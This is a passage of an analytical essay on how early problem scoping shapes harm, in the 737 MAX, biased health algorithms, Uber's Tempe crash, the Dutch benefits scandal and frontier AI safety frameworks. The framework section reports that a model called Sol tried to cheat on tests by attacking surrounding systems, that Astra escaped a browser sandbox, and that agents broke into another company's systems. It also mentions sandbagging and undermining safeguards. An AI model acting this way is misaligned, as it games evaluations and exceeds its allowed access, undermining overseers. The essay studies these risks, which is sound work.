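The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to push its nose up. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter this. When a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal part of the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

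The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing assumed pilots would readily notice the movement caused by a false activation, counter it immediately, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. Boeing used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration.

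In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report for the FAA, the international Joint Authorities Technical Review panel examined assumptions about how quickly pilots respond to faults. Guidance written for test pilots often allowed one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. Manufacturers seem to have treated those four seconds as a prediction about airline pilots. The panel found no studies that supported the figures, and traced the three-second reaction time to the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots more closely.

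#### What followed from the assumption

Boeing classified a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A "major" failure might increase the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control, but would not normally destroy it. Indonesia's accident investigators, quoted by AirInsight, concluded that this rating meant Boeing did not have to do a more rigorous analysis. MCAS went into service without comparing readings from the two sensors, which left the pilots as the main safeguard. They were unlikely to know about MCAS, because its description had been removed from the draft crew manual during certification.

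Boeing tested the assumption about pilots in a simulator. The testers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault that could activate MCAS. On a real flight, that fault would also shake the control column and trigger warnings about airspeed and altitude. The test pilots therefore had one clear problem to solve, without the other confusing problems that airline pilots would face at the same time.

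#### When the function changed

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds, but in March 2016 it decided to revise it to improve handling at low speeds too. Indonesia's investigators, quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), found that Boeing raised the limit on a single stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, far beyond the figure in the original safety assessment.

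The higher limit made the pilots' speed much more important. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second. If we apply that rate to both limits, one false activation would have moved it this far before the pilot responded:

| Time before the pilot responds | With a limit of 0.6° | With a limit of 2.5° |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.54° | 0.54° |
| 4 seconds | 0.60° | 1.08° |
| 10 seconds | 0.60° | 2.50° |

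The old limit stopped the movement after little more than two seconds, so slow and quick pilots had to deal with the same amount of it. With the new limit, a pilot who took ten seconds to respond had to deal with more than twice as much movement as one who took four.

Accounts differ on whether Boeing revisited the classification. According to the NTSB, pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator after the change, and the rating stayed the same. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the formal system safety assessment. That assessment covered revision C of the software requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The panel saw no documented safety analysis of the software after revision C. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case and that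 adding low speeds therefore required no new assessment.

Both accounts can be true if Boeing asked pilots for a new judgment but did not redo the analysis. They are harder to reconcile on the simulator tests. AirlineRatings reports the Indonesian finding that Boeing never tested the full 2.5 degrees at low speed in a simulator, while Boeing told the NTSB that its simulator evaluations had included movement to the maximum. Whatever the pilots saw, Boeing appears to have checked the rating without checking the assumption behind it. It also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one because it assumed the crew would fully correct each of them.

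#### The evidence from the flights

Doubts about such assumptions predated the aircraft. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry found that existing methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory".

The next warning came in October 2018, on the last flight before the first crash, when a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX set off MCAS several times. The crew then switched off the electric control of the stabilizer, completed the flight by hand, and reported the airspeed and altitude warnings to an engineer. They had reacted more slowly than Boeing assumed pilots would, although their success seemed to show that pilots could cope.

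On the aircraft's next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 activations in six minutes before losing control. All 189 people on board died. The FAA responded on 7 November with an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to follow the existing procedure. The agency had learned that a sensor could cause the problem but still relied on the crew to solve it.

In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced a similar fault. The first automatic movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to correct it about three seconds after it ended. The crew apparently used the cutout switches, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim. It crashed, killing 157 people. Three days later the FAA grounded the 737 MAX in the United States. The first three safety issues that FAA (2022) lists in its review of the aircraft concern the single sensor, the repeated commands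 and how far MCAS could move the stabilizer. All three are design problems that the original assessment had left to the pilots to handle.

#### Would a wider scope have been enough?

A wider scope would probably have revealed the hazard. The rules for a modified aircraft covered the changed parts and the parts affected by a change. The sensor fell into neither group, because Boeing had kept it from the previous model and MCAS did not affect it, even though MCAS depended on it. The panel therefore recommended that the rules also cover parts that *affect* a change.

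In another analysis, Boeing had considered only the worst combination of sensor failures, in which one sensor failed completely and the other gave false readings. Because it had already rated that combination as catastrophic, it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. Nobody noticed that a single false reading had become far more dangerous.

Weak review might still have let the design through. The FAA first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review but later delegated them to Boeing's certification organisation, which had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Hazard information reached the agency too late to influence the design, and descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents.

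The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This makes it hard to separate the effects of scope from those of review, because a reviewer who had asked about the sensor would have widened the scope. The evidence that money or schedule directly caused the omission is weaker. Hurried paperwork and pressure on staff fit that explanation, but the panel did not establish that either was a cause.

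### Selection and hindsight

Accident reports cover only projects where something went wrong, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a narrow scope does harm. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 projects, 900 rest on an unexamined assumption. Nine of those 900 have a serious accident, as does one of the other 100. The accident rate is 1% in both groups, so the assumption made no difference, but nine of the ten accident reports would still describe a project with an unexamined assumption.

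The early assumptions surely had some effect in the three cases here, where investigators can trace the steps from assumption to injury. But the example shows why more accident reports would not measure that effect. Measuring it would require examining projects that ended well, and those rarely produce a report.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error as the Therac-25 in Tyler, but its independent circuits kept the beam off, so nobody was hurt. At the University of Chicago, the machine's fuses and breakers tripped whenever new students began to practise on it, sometimes three times a week. Nobody recognised the error until the Therac-25 accidents prompted a physicist to investigate. Because of the independent circuits, a safety analysis of the Therac-20 could have ignored software errors without harming any patients.

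Boeing's assumptions about pilots have a similar history. The company used them for all its models, and the panel put the recent worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Given that record, an engineer in 2016 had more reason to rely on the assumptions than the two crashes alone suggest. The record does not prove the assumptions right, however, because most flights never test them.

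*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know it. A reader who knows about the hot pipe on the Nimrod will notice every old report of a fuel leak, but a safety engineer in 2003 would have had to pick out those reports from many others that never led to an accident. Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss is plausible, but he reached it knowing where the fire had started.

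Warnings written before the outcome offer some protection against this bias. The Therac-25 evidence is therefore strong for the period after Hamilton, when several people asked in writing for an independent check on the turntable. It is weaker for 1983, because there is no record of anyone objecting to the fault tree at the time, though such a record may be missing. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents and that only partial information exists about how AECL developed the software.

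Investigators also have to decide which of many causes to emphasise. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that the Indonesian investigation listed nine contributing factors. Besides Boeing's assumptions, the investigators faulted the airline's maintenance, the pilots and a company that had supplied a component. Better maintenance might have prevented the crash and left the assumption about pilots in place, with no accident report to draw attention to it.

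## AI systems whose first problem statement left people out

Boeing made its assumption about pilots in a formal safety analysis, where investigators could later find it. A team building a machine-learning system can make an equally important assumption before any safety analysis starts, when it decides what the system should predict. The system learns from a measurable outcome, called the *target variable*, but practical aims such as "find the patients who need help" rarely come with one. Researchers call the step from aim to target variable *problem formulation*.

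If nobody has recorded the outcome that matters, the team uses a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Suppose the homework company wants a filter that blocks harmful answers, but it has records only of complaints, not of harm. Its engineers label each past conversation by whether the subscriber complained, train the filter on most of them and keep the rest as a test. Adults complain about wrong explanations, but a ten-year-old who follows the chatbot's diet advice does not complain, so the engineers label her conversation harmless.

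### How a car-loan project changed its question

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe this step in a real company. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large US internet firm. A subsidiary collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The target changed several times:

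1. The business team decided that a good lead was a person whose purchase a dealer could finance.
2. Dealers had different rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to say yes. But few dealers shared their decisions with the company.
3. The team turned to credit scores as a proxy for dealers' decisions. It had approximate scores for about 10% of its leads and hoped to predict the rest.
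4. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the target became whether the score was above 500.

The resulting model was at best slightly better than a coin flip, and the company halted the project.

Matching would have given nearly everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, while the cut-off at 500 would have kept a person with a score of 480 from reaching any, even if some dealers had financed such people before. But matching would also have repeated whatever prejudices the dealers already had, so Passi and Barocas do not conclude that it was fairer. The team debated neither point. Its choices depended much more on the available data and the price of buying more.

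This is mixed evidence on lock-in. The team changed its target easily, so it was not locked into its first formulation. But it made the changes because it lacked data, and none of them took borrowers' interests into account. When the project failed, a business analyst blamed the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another and no longer mentioned the difficulty of defining a good lead. The system was never put into use, and this is only one case, although Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several others at the firm.

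Even a small change to a prediction target can change whom a system selects. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) cites research on choosing taxpayers for audit, in which a model that predicted how many dollars a person had misreported selected a very different group from one that predicted whether the amount exceeded a threshold. Yet teams usually make such choices informally and by intuition, according to *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020).

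### Why accuracy and fairness checks can pass

Suppose the homework company tests its filter on 1,000 conversations. Forty of them caused harm, 30 to adults who complained and 10 to children who did not. The filter blocks only the 30. According to the test, it caught every harmful conversation with no false alarms, but it actually missed a quarter of them. If the engineers improved the filter to block the other ten as well, the test would count those ten as false alarms, and the filter would score worse.

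More test data of the same kind would not help. Passi and Barocas point out that a team cannot detect a model's mistakes if the training and test data contain the same wrong labels. One of their examples is using arrests as a proxy for crime. If the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a model can predict arrests accurately and still be wrong about crime. A fairness check that compares error rates between groups has the same weakness if it uses arrests to decide what counts as an error.

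A check can also fail because it covers too little of the system. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) call this the *framing trap* in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, where "frame" means scope. They distinguish three boundaries. The narrowest contains only the model and lets a team check how well outputs follow from inputs. A wider one includes the choice of data and labels, which lets the team compare groups. The widest also includes the people and institutions that act on the output.

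One example is a tool that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. A judge sees the score and decides whether to release the defendant, so a guarantee about the tool's recommendations doesn't extend to who goes to jail. In a hypothetical case, the tool recommends detaining 30% of defendants in each of two groups. If judges follow those recommendations 90% of the time for one group and 50% for the other, and detain no one else, they detain 27% of the first group and 15% of the second.

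If a team widens the boundary to include the judges, it has to predict how they will behave, and it may get this wrong. But leaving them out amounts to assuming that they always follow the tool.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Even if all of this is true, poor data, commercial pressure or a harsh law might have hurt the same people whatever target the engineers had chosen. To test whether the problem formulation caused the harm, researchers would have to change the target, keep everything else the same, and see whether the harm goes away. They came close to doing this for a US health-care algorithm. The evidence is less direct for a fatal crash in Arizona and a benefits scandal in the Netherlands. Like accident reports, the three cases cannot show how often a poor formulation does harm.

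### Health-care costs in place of health needs

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so many systems use commercial software to decide who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

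The developers decided early on to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year as a proxy for their need for care. The software did not use race as an input. At the hospital the researchers studied, it automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

The researchers had the scores, the inputs and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The software worked by the developers' own measure, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and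 anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

These results are compatible because the health system spent about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If, for example, it spent $1,000 a year per condition on White patients and $800 on Black patients, a correct cost prediction of $4,000 would mean four conditions for a White patient and five for a Black patient. More accurate cost predictions would not close that gap.

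Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the target. They looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
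| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to illness almost doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group. A separate simulation raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5% by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. That simulation used the patients' actual later health, which is unavailable when a model makes its predictions, so the results in the table are a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

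Doctors had the final say for many patients, but their decisions corrected little, if any, of the gap in who was selected. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% under random selection among patients with similar scores and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health had been chosen. If 26.9% is taken as the correct figure, the doctors' decisions closed about 10% of the gap, and even that small difference could easily be due to chance.

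The sceptic's explanations don't fit this case well. The cost data were good, and information about illness was in the same hospital's records. Incentives help to explain why the developers chose costs, since the programmes exist partly to save money and a professional comparison of ten such products had judged them by how well they predicted costs. But predicting avoidable costs would also have served that aim, and that target raised the Black share by half. Unequal access to care was the deeper cause of the gap in spending. A different target does not remove that cause and only stops the software from treating lower spending as better health. Even a count of illnesses may understate the needs of people who get fewer diagnoses because they see doctors less often.

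After finding the problem, the outside researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer soon tried a first correction, replacing the model's target with one that combined health and costs and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper appeared in October 2019, at least four years after the earliest records in the study, the manufacturer had not yet added the change to its product, and the researchers were helping it, unpaid, to develop a future version.

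### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at a point with no crosswalk. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes what the car's software did.

The software sorted each object it detected into a class and then predicted where the object would go. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would usually continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, although it could still predict a path from her speed as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

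| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
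| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software recognised an emergency only at the point shown in the last row. Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second in such cases, to avoid reacting violently to false alarms. It then began to slow the car gently and sounded an alert. The human operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

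By a rough calculation, the car could just have stopped in time if the software had predicted that the woman would cross the road once it classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact, even after three seconds of inconsistent classifications. The software limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared and built it up gradually, so at 44 mph the car needed about 41 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed.

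Other people at Uber knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks. The company trained its operators to handle them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet the NTSB found that the software's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

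#### What else could have saved her?

Bad data explain little of this crash, because the system reported no sensor faults and detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The other explanations are much stronger. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted it with an automatic braking system that Uber switched off during tests, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

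Incentives mattered too. In autumn 2017, Uber went from two operators per car to one, which let it put more test cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two. Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission or show how it would manage the risks.

Any one of several changes might therefore have saved the woman's life, and it makes little sense to divide the blame into percentages. The assumption about pedestrians still mattered because it made the car depend on the other safeguards in a situation that Uber could expect regularly. State law prohibited her crossing, and roadside signs directed people to the crosswalk, but these rules, like the chatbot's adults-only rule, did not reliably predict what people would do.

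The death revealed the problem, and Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. By September 2018, it had a version of the software that kept an object's earlier positions when the object was reclassified. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, this version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her. Uber had changed many things at once, so the simulation cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new treatment of jaywalkers. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a 25 mph limit, using two operators per car and keeping Volvo's braking system switched on. By late 2019, Arizona still had no safety-focused process for approving such tests.

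### The Dutch childcare benefit

The Dutch tax administration paid parents a childcare allowance and checked their claims for fraud, partly with software that scored applications for risk. According to NL Times' account of a later inquiry, *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024), the government's thinking about social security had shifted over the years from helping people to preventing fraud and abuse. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay tens of thousands of euros.

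*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a committee report from the Dutch House of Representatives, found that a fraud investigation could begin with "an administrative error without malicious intent", as quoted by the Associated Press. A parent who filled in a form wrongly could therefore end up in the same category as one who invented a childcare bill.

The aim of catching fraud easily leads to a measure of success that leaves out the people harmed. Suppose an office demands €20,000 from each of 1,000 families, of whom 100 committed fraud and 900 did not. If the office judges itself by the money it reclaims, it can report €20 million, of which €18 million comes from innocent families, and each false accusation raises the total. To see the harm, the office would have to count the families it wrongly accused, and the aim of catching fraud does not prompt it to do so.

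The Council of State, the Netherlands' highest administrative court, should have been an independent check on the tax office but kept approving the "all or nothing approach" even after its disastrous consequences were known, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Under that approach, a small fault in the paperwork could cost a family its entire allowance. Anyone who judged the tax office's decisions by how often the court overturned them would have been misled, much as a team is when its test data contain the same errors as its training data.

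#### Framing or the law?

The legal explanation is strongest in this case. A better risk score might have sent fewer innocent parents to investigators, but those it did send could still have lost everything over a minor mistake. The software affected which parents officials investigated, but the law and its interpretation largely determined what happened to them. The later inquiry also blamed stricter fraud legislation, as well as digitisation and budget cuts that left people with less help completing forms.

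If scope means the decisions that a team makes at the start of an assessment, the Dutch case is weaker evidence for its influence than the health-care study is. No one has rerun the benefit system with a different target and the same laws. The law may itself have been a result of framing, since politicians had defined the problem as fraud, but counting this as early scope stretches the idea to cover a whole country's politics.

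Correction was also slowest here. The MPs Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt campaigned for the families, and Leijten argued that officials had systematically missed the warning signs (DutchNews, *Renske Leijten*, 2020). One MP told DutchNews (2021) that he had spent three years on the work, almost full time, with another MP and two journalists, using parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests. He complained that politicians had "no feedback loop" for learning when a law was not working.

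The Council of State apologised to parents in 2021. In February 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry concluded that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens. Many parents were still waiting for effective compensation then, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, the inquiry's first witnesses, were still trying to get their children back from foster care. Gerda had told the inquiry in September 2023 that the government had kept them for nine years.

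## How risk categories decide what frontier models are tested for

The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as *frontier models*, publish lists of the harms they watch for, which nobody required the Dutch tax office to do for its fraud checks. These lists appear in documents called *frontier safety frameworks*. Twelve companies published one after the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and new laws increasingly use these documents to hold the companies to account. A framework names a few kinds of severe harm and states how capable a model must be in each area before the company has to act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes common features, including conditions for halting development and a procedure for updating the policy.

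### From a category to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Six steps lead from a category to a release decision.

1. Staff write a *threat model*, an account of how a capability could cause severe harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people by the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
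2. They set two thresholds. A model with "High" capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, and one with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger.
3. They run automated tests with pass marks fixed in advance.
4. A committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper studies by experts first.
5. If the model has crossed one, staff list the ways harm could happen in the planned release, choose safeguards for each, and measure how well the safeguards work.
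6. The committee recommends releasing the model, testing it further or adding safeguards. Senior managers decide, and the company publishes its findings, usually in a *system card*, a report on the model's tests and safeguards.

GPT-6 Astra went through these steps for cyberattacks in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While solving it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran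 commands on the computer running it. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

The safeguards had to cover both malicious users and a model that attacks something on its own. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough and released Astra on 3 September, at first limiting its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

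The cyber category delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. OpenAI also tests for risks outside its categories, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports on fraud, destructive actions in workplace software and the treatment of users under 18. But the categories determine which results start the formal process that can stop a release. They also affect which updates go through that process, because the framework applies to releases with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. Under that rule, an update that made a model far more persuasive but no better at hacking, biology or AI research would not need a new assessment.

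### Benchmarks as a source of error

Even in a tracked category, the verdict depends partly on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the documentation of 26 popular benchmarks and lists 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it for a decision, along with 196 remedies.

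The BenchRisk scoring system gives each failure mode a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1. Each remedy a benchmark adopts lowers one or both, and the benchmark earns points for the risk removed. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can tune their models to it. This failure mode has a severity of 0.8, and restricting the runs cuts its likelihood by 0.7, to 0.3. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so the benchmark earns 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points.

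All 26 benchmarks had significant risks in at least one of five areas: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity. OpenAI worried about ExploitBench's longevity, because a benchmark loses its value once the answers get into training data. Testing on a new set of flaws could fix that. Poor comprehensiveness is harder to notice, because a good score doesn't show which tasks the benchmark left out.

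BenchRisk has the same limitation as the chatbot's hazard list. It gives points only for failure modes that McGregor and colleagues had found, and they kept finding new ones as they read more benchmarks. The scores also depend on judgment. When five of the co-authors separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 remedies.

### Persuasion comes off the list

The first version of the framework, which OpenAI published as a beta in 2023, tracked persuasion and included a process for finding unknown categories of risk. The version of April 2025 dropped persuasion and introduced five criteria. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets all of them:

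- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm meets OpenAI's definition.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm on the same scale, at the same cost or with the same skills using the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

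OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would address persuasion through its ban on political manipulation and its investigations of influence campaigns, and would keep studying how its models affect people emotionally.

It did not go through the criteria one by one, but measurement was probably not the main obstacle, since OpenAI had rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness in the model's 2024 system card. The last criterion is much harder for persuasion to meet, because a campaign that slowly shifts opinion does no sudden damage, and it is hard to show that the damage can't be repaired.

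Whether persuasion counts as a severe risk depends on how assessors add up the harm. If a chatbot with 500 million users talks one in 100,000 of them each year into a decision that leaves them gravely injured, that is 5,000 people a year. This total satisfies "thousands", but each event injures only one person, so an assessor who thinks of severe harm as a single disaster would not count these injuries.

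OpenAI dropped persuasion from its first list without moving it to the second, its *Research Categories*, which covers capabilities that don't meet the criteria but for which the company promises to develop threat models and tests. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons there in 2025 because nobody can fully study them without classified information. The second list also includes *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and the undermining of safeguards.

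A research category can still affect a release, but mostly through the tracked categories. For example, OpenAI has to consider a model's tendency to undermine its safeguards if the model also has High capability in a tracked category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, notes that cyber capability is the only main category that triggers safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself.

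### What changed in 2026

In May 2026 the subject returned under the name "harmful manipulation", one of four systemic risks listed in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU.

| Risk | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, with thresholds | Three tiers of capability |
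| Cyberattacks | Tracked, with thresholds | Three tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, with thresholds | Part of "loss of control", with three tiers |
| Autonomy, deception and evading oversight | Research only | Part of "loss of control", with exploratory tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Listed, but threat models still in development |
| Persuasion or manipulation | On neither list | Listed, but without tiers |

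OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, which can involve many accounts over several months and would not show up in a laboratory test. But monitoring finds a harm only after it has begun, and someone still has to decide what to look for. Without tiers, no test result for manipulation can reach a threshold that would hold back a release.

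OpenAI announced a broader revision of its Preparedness Framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), after its agents had broken into another company's systems in July. It promised to extend the framework to safeguards throughout training. The announced changes concern monitoring, alignment and security, and the announcement does not mention persuasion. The decision on Astra two weeks later still used the 2025 Critical cyber threshold almost word for word.

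One of the new safeguards goes beyond the old categories. Before employees could use Astra, the model had to pass an alignment evaluation. OpenAI had never made misalignment a tracked category, so it can now block a model's internal use because of a result outside the three categories.

### Other developers, other lists

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk categories, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Two companies with similar products reached different conclusions about the same capability, so the evidence alone can't have settled the matter.

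Anthropic has changed the form of its framework more than OpenAI has. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy tied capability levels to required safeguards. Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In 2025 the policy had thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but it left cyberattacks, a binding category at OpenAI, for further study.

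Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and rules for risk reports, and puts its notes on the old safety levels in an appendix. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the rewrite's basic design principle is flexibility and argues that the change broke promises people had relied on.

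In principle, a company can add a new risk to a flexible report before anyone has agreed on a threshold for it. But a flexible report also gives outsiders less to hold the company to, so the choice of reviewers matters more. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

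### The case for a short list

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI defended its 2025 changes as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most", and there are good reasons to want such a focus.

A binding category takes substantial resources because it requires a threat model, tests, safeguards and people to review them for every major release. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company that divided its safety staff evenly among thirty kinds of harm might not understand any of them well enough to stop, say, a biological attack.

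Testing for more categories also produces more false alarms. Suppose the test for each category wrongly flags 5% of safe releases as dangerous, and the errors are independent. With three categories, 14% of safe releases would set off at least one false alarm, compared with 64% for twenty categories. Managers who see a false alarm at most releases will start to ignore the tests or raise the thresholds, so a longer list could stop fewer dangerous models.

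Measurability matters for a similar reason. If no test can show whether a model has crossed a threshold, no one can enforce it. A poor test may be worse than none, because managers can mistake a pass for evidence of safety.

The best argument for focusing on severe harms follows from the view that later work can repair a poor start. When harms are small, frequent and visible, the company can learn from the first cases what it missed. After the first engineered pandemic, there may be no chance to learn. Assessors cannot foresee everything, so before release they should spend most of their effort on harms that could not be repaired later, and correct the rest through experience. OpenAI's criterion "instantaneous or irremediable" selects roughly these harms.

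I find this convincing as a reason to have few grounds for stopping a release. It is a much weaker reason to look for only a few kinds of harm, since an inexpensive search that couldn't block a release would avoid most of the drawbacks. The argument also works only if someone notices the smaller harms later, and harms such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) can be hard to see in individual conversations. Under the measurability criterion, a risk can stay off the list because it has been neglected, since tests exist mainly for risks that people have already chosen to study. Research categories are a sensible answer to this, but only for the risks they include.

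### European rules on scope

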